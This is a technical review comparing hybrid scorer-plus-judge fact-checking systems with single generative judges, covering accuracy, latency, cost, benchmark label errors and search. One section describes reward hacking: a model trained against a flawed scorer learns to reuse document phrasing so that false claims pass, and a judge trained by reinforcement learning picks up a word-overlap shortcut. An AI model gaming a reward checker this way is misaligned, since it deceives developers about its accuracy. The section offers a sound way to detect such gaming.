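Escalating cases by unfamiliarity clearly beat escalating them at random. But even after escalating 44% of the cases, the scorer and judge together were six points behind the judge alone. On the pairs with the most misleading style, the scorer alone got 44.9% right, worse than guessing, and the two models together got only 65.3%, against 78.9% for the judge alone. Many of the scorer's errors were therefore in cases it didn't escalate.

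A builder can watch for this problem by also sending the judge a small random sample of the claims the scorer decides. If 15% of claims are already escalated, a 2% sample of the rest would send the judge about 1.7% more of all claims. If the two models' verdicts start to differ more often on that sample, the scorer may be receiving text it can't score reliably.

### Speed and falling prices

In Li and colleagues' tests, Jev's median response time was 0.15 seconds, compared with 1.89 for GPT-6 Astra. They also ran both models together live on 510 preference pairs, and Jev escalated 46.5% of them to GPT-6. The median time fell from 2.10 seconds with GPT-6 alone to 0.27. The slowest 5% of cases took more than 4.26 seconds, compared with 4.49 for GPT-6 alone, because an escalated case has to wait for both models. In the harder live test, where Jev escalated 74% of the pairs, the median was 1.87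 seconds, compared with 1.91 for GPT-6 alone.

The gain also shrinks if a user has to wait for a whole response to pass the check. Suppose each claim has a 17% chance of going to the judge, as on HaluEval. If these chances were independent, a response with ten claims would need no call to the judge only 0.83¹⁰ ≈ 16% of the time. The other 84% of responses would take at least as long as one call to the judge, even if the system checked all the claims in parallel.

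Jing and colleagues timed GPT-4 and HHEM separately on Expedia's data. GPT-4 took 6.82 seconds per check when it explained its rating and 1.54 seconds when it didn't. HHEM took 0.007 seconds, averaged over batches of 32. They recommend a fast model for the first pass and a stronger one to write explanations for human auditors, who can usually wait a few seconds.

Their prices, like MiniCheck's, show how much the saving depends on the judge. A GPT-4 check cost $0.0452 and a GPT-4o mini check cost $0.0003, about 150 times less. Sending 15% of claims to GPT-4 would have cost at least $6.78 per 1,000 claims, compared with $0.30 for having GPT-4o mini check them all. GPT-4o mini was somewhat less accurate, but switching to it would have been the better choice for a builder who only wanted to save money.

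A cheaper judge can also make escalation better value. On Li and colleagues' mixed set, Jev with the older GPT-5.6 Sol as its judge scored 91.2% at $1.30 per 1,000 items, compared with 90.0% at $7.60 for GPT-6 Astra alone.

The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. At Li and colleagues' prices, a company that checks a million claims and escalates 15% of them to the judge saves about $10,300. If the judge's price fell 13-fold each year and the scorer's stayed the same, the saving would be about $750 after one year and $17 after two. If both prices fell equally fast, the saving would remain 85% of the bill but come to only about $60 after two years, hardly enough to pay for labelling the 100 claims needed to set a threshold.

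Epoch AI's estimate applies to a fixed level of performance, but many users will move to newer, more expensive judges. The saving also remains large for anyone who checks billions of claims, such as to reward accurate answers during training. For everyone else, the scorer's speed will probably become a better reason to use escalation than its price.

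## Where a single generative model does better

Most of the judges that hybrids have beaten had no task-specific training and no worked examples in the prompt, and many had no search tool. A judge with any of these is harder to beat. A judge can also be more accurate than its benchmark score suggests, because some of the benchmark's labels are wrong and count its correct answers as errors.

### Wrong labels and a cleaned benchmark

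Seo and colleagues measured how much faulty labels affect the ranking of checkers. They took claims from 14 datasets: the 11 in LLM-AggreFact, plus SciFact (scientific claims), HoVer and CoverBench (claims about complex material such as financial tables). They discarded claims that nobody could check, such as "This is not considered overpopulation", and claims that repeated the document almost word for word. That left 1,749 examples, which they searched for bad labels in three steps:

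1. Four language models, including GPT-4o, gave a verdict on every claim and explained it.
2. Where a verdict differed from the label, GPT-4o-mini assessed whether the explanation was complete, coherent and faithful.
3. Two researchers read each of the 344 examples with an explanation that passed all three tests. They corrected the label if both found the model's reasoning right and saw nothing debatable, and set the example aside if it was ambiguous.

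They found 117 wrong labels (6.7%) and 159 ambiguous examples (9.1%). In the other 68 cases, the model was wrong. One ambiguous example has a document about "United" and a claim about the "Red Devils". A reader would call the claim supported only if they knew that this is Manchester United's nickname.

The table gives macro F1 and rank for seven of the nine checkers in the comparison. None had examples in its prompt. The "R1" models are open models trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning.

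| Checker | Before cleaning | Rank | After cleaning | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | 76.0 | 1 | 86.0 | 1 |
| o1 (2024) | 72.7 | 3 | 85.4 | 2 |
| R1-Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8 | 4 | 82.9 | 3 |
| R1-Llama 3.3 70B | 69.7 | 5 | 81.7 | 4 |
| MiniCheck, 7B | 73.4 | 2 | 81.2 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68.9 | 6 | 81.2 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0 | 9 | 67.2 | 9 |

MiniCheck seemed to beat o1 and two other reasoning models on the original labels, but it did worse than all three on the cleaned set. It still matched a general model more than four times its size on the cleaned set.

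The cleaning method probably exaggerates this change. Seo and colleagues rechecked a label only if at least one of four language models gave a different answer. If all four matched a wrong label, the label stayed in the benchmark, and a scorer that judged the claim correctly was marked wrong. They left those four models out of the ranking, but the remaining language models probably make some of the same errors.

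The results on the ambiguous examples show how strong this selection is. On these, o1 had a macro F1 of 9.4 and MiniCheck 30.9, both far below random guessing. The examples are in the set because a language model disagreed with their labels, so similar models are almost bound to do badly on them. Removing the examples therefore helps those models more than it helps MiniCheck. By a rough calculation, the removal accounts for about two of the five points that o1 gained relative to MiniCheck, and the corrected labels account for the rest.

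*DeepFact* describes a similar effect with a judge that searches for evidence. Its verdicts matched 84.6% of SciFact's labels, but researchers who examined the disagreements put its accuracy at 94.7%. This check was also one-sided, because nobody re-examined the labels that the judge agreed with. Still, both results suggest that a benchmark can no longer show which checker is better once its labels are wrong as often as the best checkers are.

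### Worked examples in the prompt

Seo and colleagues added nine worked examples to the prompts, three each of supported claims, contradicted claims and claims with insufficient evidence. The scores are macro F1 on the cleaned benchmark, where MiniCheck scored 81.2.

| Judge | No examples | Nine examples |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 85.4 | 88.7 |
| GPT-4o | 83.3 | 87.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 82.0 | 86.0 |
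| Qwen2.5 32B | 81.2 | 83.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.2 | 73.9 |

The examples made the prompt longer but widened o1's lead over MiniCheck from 4.2 points to 7.5. GPT-4o scored between 86.4 and 87.4 with four other sets of nine examples, so the choice of examples hardly mattered. But Llama 3.1 8B, which is about MiniCheck's size, remained seven points behind MiniCheck, so a small model seems to need training for the task as well as examples.

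The examples also made the judges stricter. Some of the ambiguous claims, like the one about the Red Devils, depend on knowledge that isn't in the document. GPT-4o accepted 91% of these without examples and 66% with them, compared with 59% for MiniCheck. An untrained judge tends to fill gaps in a document from memory, which is a mistake when the task is to decide what the document supports. A large judge can apparently learn from nine examples much of what a scorer learns from thousands of labelled claims about judging only by the document.

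### Claims that need several facts

MiniCheck's deficit comes mainly from HoVer and CoverBench, the two datasets that require the most complex reasoning. Seo and colleagues tried to fix this by training ClearCheck, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, on synthetic claims that also require complex reasoning.

To make such a claim, a language model extracts a fact from a Wikipedia page, such as that computers can execute programs. It then generates a question about that fact ("What is a computer program?") and answers it from another page. After several rounds, it combines the facts into one statement that only the whole set of pages supports. Leaving out some of the pages or changing a detail makes the statement unsupported. ClearCheck was trained on 25,200 of these examples and 57,000 from ANLI, the older collection that MiniCheck also used. A second model was trained on the ANLI examples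 alone, which isolates the effect of the new data.

| Checker | LLM-AggreFact | SciFact | CoverBench | HoVer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, nine examples | 85.4 | 93.2 | 75.1 | 85.3 |
| MiniCheck, 7B | 82.0 | 89.8 | 59.3 | 74.9 |
| Llama 8B trained on ANLI only | 80.8 | 86.5 | 58.5 | 75.6 |
| ClearCheck, 8B | 81.1 | 87.5 | 66.0 | 81.0 |

(The paper's appendix gives slightly higher figures for the same models, with similar gaps.)

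Training on the synthetic claims closed about half of the gap between the ANLI model and o1 on both difficult datasets, without lowering the results on the other two. The weakness therefore comes partly from the training data, and a builder could probably train a scorer on the same examples. A large gap of nine points remains on CoverBench.

ClearCheck can either reason in writing before its verdict or answer immediately, and its overall macro F1 was 83.8 both ways. A version trained only to answer immediately scored 80.9. Training on written reasoning therefore seems to have helped, although writing it out for each claim did not improve accuracy.

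### A one-billion-parameter judge

Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026), in *ThinknCheck*, came to the opposite conclusion about reasoning. They had GPT-4o-mini write out its reasoning for the claims in LLM-AggreFact's development set, which is open for training and tuning. They dropped the claims where GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the label, a fifth of the total, and trained a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on the remaining 24,100. On the test set, this model had a balanced accuracy of 78.1%, against 77.4% for the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck and 77.2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model prompted without examples.

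The small judge beat MiniCheck, a model seven times as large, by 0.7 points. That is impressive, but only the small judge had been trained on claims from the same datasets as the test. The comparison doesn't show how MiniCheck would do with the same training.

When Rao and colleagues trained the model to answer without reasoning, its balanced accuracy was 57.5%, barely above the untrained model's 55.7%. They conclude that the reasoning is essential. That is hard to reconcile with the original MiniCheck, which reached 74.7% in a single pass with 770 million parameters. The version without reasoning also scored 21.7% on SciFact, where a model that had learned nothing would score about 50% by guessing, so something may have gone wrong in the training or in the software that read its answers.

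A single pass is therefore enough for most LLM-AggreFact claims, and the argument for written reasoning depends on harder ones. Even there, longer reasoning isn't always better. Rao and colleagues found that the small judge was most accurate when its answers were of medium length. In its shortest answers, the judge often approved a claim because it shared words with the document, and in its longest, it was too cautious. Harder claims also tend to produce longer reasoning, so length itself may not cause the lower accuracy of long answers.

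### Small judges that search

A small generative model can also learn to find its own evidence. *EAVer* describes a judge, built on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, that checks a whole response in one continuous run:

1. It lists the claims in the response, rates its confidence in each as high, medium or low, and groups claims about the same subject.
2. If its confidence is high for every claim in a group, it gives its verdicts at once. Otherwise, it runs one search for the group.
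3. It condenses the search results into a short memo, which remains available for later claims.
4. It labels each claim supported or unsupported.

A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the training demonstrations. It was given the correct labels but had to reach them through real searches or common knowledge, without mentioning that it had the answers. Automatic checks discarded any demonstration with a wrong verdict, a formatting error or a reference to the answer key. The 8B model had no access to the answer key and learned by imitating the remaining 1,447 demonstrations, which contain about 19,000 verdicts.

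The researchers tested it on FaStFact-Bench, a set of long answers whose claims people had labelled and which was not used in training. FIRE, the strongest earlier search-based checker on this benchmark, alternates between searching and judging for each claim. GPT-4.1 is an OpenAI model from 2025.

| Checker | Macro F1 | Unsupported claims accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained, no search | 54.3 | 89.7 |
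| FIRE with GPT-4.1 | 69.3 | 48.1 |
| GPT-4.1, no search | 70.7 | 61.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no search | 72.2 | 42.1 |
| EAVer, Qwen3-8B | 74.1 | 35.9 |

Training and search together improved the same 8B model by almost 20 points without a scorer. EAVer also needed about 3 searches per response, compared with 38 for FIRE.

Its small lead over Claude Opus 4.8 is less informative because Claude had no search tool. The macro F1 also covers only the claims on each checker's list that match the human annotators' list. Checkers split a response into claims differently, so each row of the table covers a somewhat different set. The tests included no hybrid with a scoring head.

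A judge's stated confidence may be an unreliable guide to which claims to escalate. On a second dataset, EAVer was right on 85% of the claims it rated high confidence, 67% of those it rated medium and 80% of those it rated low. The researchers suggest that low-confidence claims often contain unusual names, which make for precise searches, whereas familiar subjects lead to vague ones.

AI21 Labs, a language model developer, trained a judge for a different job, choosing among answers. Several models propose answers, and the judge runs its own searches to accept or reject each one. Freund, in *You don't need a frontier model. You need a verifier*, reports results on FACTS Search, a set of questions that require web search. Accuracy rose from 83.3% to 93.4% with Claude Opus as the judge, and reached 92.9% with an 8-billion-parameter judge that AI21 had trained on about 6,000 examples. The best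 single model in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, published in December 2025, was Gemini 3 Pro with 83.8%.

The half-point difference between the two judges means very little, because the samples had only 100 questions and the standard error is about 2.5 points. The ten-point gain over having no judge is more convincing. When the answers came only from open models, the small judge raised accuracy from 60.1% to 77.0%, at $0.017 per question, and Claude Opus raised it to 80.4%. The judge does the same job as a scorer in best-of-N, but Freund gives no result for a scorer.

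### Training and search, or the scoring head

The results so far suggest that training and evidence explain more of the hybrids' gains than the scoring head does. The generative Llama model scored 81.1 on the cleaned benchmark when trained only on ANLI, almost the same as MiniCheck's 81.2. It scored 83.8 when the multi-hop examples were added to its training data, and 73.9 with no training and nine examples in its prompt.

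The evidence a model is given can make an even larger difference. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same instructions with different evidence for 63 real-world claims from AVeriTeC. Its accuracy was 81.0% with the claim alone, 87.3% with evidence chosen by human annotators, and only 38.1% with passages from a simple word-matching search. On 55 climate claims, the figures were 69.1%, 70.9% and 60.0%. The samples are small, but the drop of more than 40 points on AVeriTeC is far too large to be chance.

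That drop also means that giving a hybrid and a judge the same search results may not be a fair comparison. If the results are poor, a strong judge may do worse than it would from memory, and it would probably have written better queries. A builder choosing between complete systems should let each one search in its own way, and use identical evidence only to study the scorer.

The head may still contribute something. DiVA lacks the control that would test this directly, a judge trained on the same pairs and records. But in mathematics, Zhang and colleagues found that a one-word answer worked about as well as a head, and ClearCheck's one-word verdicts were as accurate as its reasoned ones. If the head and the one-word answer are equally accurate, the scorer's advantage is that it doesn't write out its reasoning, which a generative model can also avoid by answering in one word.

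### Frontier judges with search

The strongest rival to the pair would be a current frontier model that can search, read whole documents and reason. *DeepFact* tests something close to this on AI-written research reports. For each claim, the judge reads the whole report for context, plans its searches, summarises the documents it finds and asks detailed follow-up questions about each. It repeats this until it has enough evidence.

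The judge was right on 87.2% of the 621 test claims with GPT-5, a 2025 model, and on 83.4% with GPT-4.1. Earlier checkers that used only search snippets got at most 58.5% with GPT-4.1. Claims in research reports seldom match a single passage, and when the snippets contained no match, these checkers usually labeled the claim "unsupported".

The labels may favour this judge. Specialists with PhD-level training, working alone, labelled only 60.8% of a hidden set of test claims correctly. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% over three further rounds in which they reviewed the verdicts of AI judges. Two of the three judges were versions of the one the paper then tested. The specialists rejected many wrong suggestions, but some of the judge's mistakes may have become labels.

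Frontier models also judge claims well when they are given the evidence. *SciTrue* (2026), an entry in a contest on checking scientific claims, names GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 as its strongest single models. An ensemble that included both reached 96.2% on the contest's development data, and the paper attributes most of the remaining errors to the benchmark. Other tests are harder. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), most of 14 language models detected hallucinations with only 50% to 70% accuracy. Judging hallucinations by AI agents, which requires following a long process, was much harder for them than judging factual errors.

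None of these tests includes a hybrid with a scoring head. No published experiment seems to compare any of the four kinds of hybrid with a late-2026 frontier judge that can both search and reason. The closest experiments tested Jev alongside GPT-6 Astra, but GPT-6 had no search tool and gave verdicts without explaining them. DiVA and R2VC were compared with the 2023 version of GPT-4, and R2VC scored lower. So there is no evidence that a hybrid is more accurate than the best available judge on claims that need a search.

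### Unfamiliar subjects and long documents

A specialised model can lose accuracy when the subject changes, and published figures sometimes disagree about how much. Rao and colleagues report that the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck had a balanced accuracy of 50.0% on SciFact, against 64.7% for their own judge, and take this as evidence that reasoning helps on unfamiliar subjects. But Seo and colleagues report a macro F1 of 89.8 for the same MiniCheck on SciFact. The measures and samples differ, but hardly enough to explain the gap. A checker that always gave the same verdict would also have a balanced accuracy of exactly 50%, so the lower figure may reflect a problem with the set-up.

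Small generative checkers can have the same difficulty. VeriFastScore, the 8-billion-parameter model that lists claims with verdicts, had a macro F1 of 70.6 on its own test data and 65.0 on FaStFact-Bench. On a different search benchmark, AI21's judge accepted few wrong answers but rejected more correct ones. A small amount of further training improved the results. EAVer kept its accuracy when the data changed, perhaps because it had learned how to look for evidence as well as label claims.

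Long documents are a problem for scorers, because a scorer that has to process a document in parts can miss evidence split between two of them. The judge in *DeepFact* processed an average of 517,000 tokens per claim when it used GPT-4.1. No small scorer could process that much text, but a generative model could condense it first, as the one in DiVA does.

A larger model may not be the only remedy. In *Logic Matters in Lightweight Hallucination Classification for RAG System*, Yang and Huang (2026) built a light classifier that represents retrieved documents as points in space and uses the relationships among them, instead of reading each document separately. They report that it performs comparably to large language models, and sometimes better, including on a new dataset whose claims depend on several documents.

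### When a model learns to please the scorer

Developers also use small checkers as reward models, which rate a language model's answers during training so that it learns to produce accurate ones. Seo and colleagues point out that a large judge would usually be too expensive for this. But when the checker mistakenly gives an inaccurate answer a high score, training rewards that answer too.

Suppose a scorer wrongly accepts 5% of false claims in ordinary wording, but 40% of false claims that borrow phrases from the document. If one false claim in ten borrows phrases, the scorer accepts 8.5% of all false claims. Now suppose that training makes the language model borrow phrases in nine out of ten false claims. The scorer then accepts 36.5% of them overall, even though it hasn't changed and would perform the same on its old benchmark.

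Rao and colleagues saw a shortcut of this kind develop when they trained their small judge by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct verdicts in the right format. Its balanced accuracy ended at 74.2%, below the 78.1% of the version trained on written reasoning. It often approved a claim simply because the claim reused the document's wording, a shortcut it learned even though the reward came from true labels. A scorer with the same weakness would train a writing model to copy phrases.

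No one seems to have directly measured how quickly a fact-checking scorer loses accuracy when a language model trains against it. Training could also exploit a generative judge's weaknesses, though a judge that runs its own searches is probably harder to mislead with wording alone. A developer who uses a scorer as the reward can have such a judge check a sample of answers throughout training. If the scorer's ratings keep rising and the judge's do not, the model is probably exploiting the scorer.

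### Cost, repeatability and independence

Cost is the strongest argument for keeping a scorer. The judge in *DeepFact* cost $1.16 per claim with GPT-4.1, so checking a report with 200 claims would cost $232. Checking ten related claims at a time cut this to $0.21 per claim but lowered accuracy from 83.4% to 76.3%. But in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026), the smaller GPT-5-mini was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 at checking whether sources supported the statements that cited them. Both models were on the panel that produced the labels, which may have helped them. Where a small judge is good enough, a scorer saves much less money.

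A scorer also gives the same result each time it is given the same text, apart from tiny rounding differences, while judges often don't. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports that verdicts in chatbot comparisons vary between runs even when the judge's version is fixed. Repeatable verdicts help anyone who has to audit a decision or track quality over time. But a hybrid has this advantage only if its evidence is also fixed. DiVA's search results can change from day to day, and R2VC varies the randomness of its candidate verdicts by design.

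Independence from the model that wrote the claim is harder to assess. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) showed in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* that a judge's memory can interfere with its reading of the evidence. They asked judges to cite the sentences behind each verdict, deleted those sentences and asked again. A judge that relied on the evidence would usually switch to "not enough information". On FEVER claims, GPT-4o-mini kept 45% of its original accuracy after the first deletion, and Llama 3.1 8B kept 56%. Some of these verdicts were legitimate because other sentences in the document also settled the claim. After four rounds of deletion, though, the two models still kept 22% and 32%.

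A model's memory can also be out of date. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (*The Future of Facts*, 2026) taught eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, and then trained them on a changed answer. The models gave the new answer when asked for the cure, but they often accepted both the old and the new one when asked whether a particular answer was correct. For the same reason, a judge without search could approve a claim that a former officeholder is still in office.

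Training can correct the first of these problems without a scorer. Deng and colleagues trained the Llama model on each claim twice, once with the full evidence and once with the key sentences removed and "not enough information" as the answer. When they then deleted the evidence it cited, the model kept only 1% of its accuracy on FEVER, and 4% to 8% on scientific, climate and COVID-19 claims that it hadn't trained on. Its accuracy with the full evidence rose from 83% to 96% on FEVER. Ordinary fine-tuning made the problem worse. That version kept 89% of its accuracy, probably because its training data included no claims with insufficient evidence. MiniCheck's synthetic documents with one sentence missing are based on the same idea.

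A scorer isn't automatically independent either. A Llama model with 405 billion parameters generated the synthetic training data for the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck, and Jev shared most of its confident errors with language-model judges. Someone who wants an independent check on a particular model should measure how often the checker and the model are wrong on the same claims, whether the checker is a scorer or a judge.
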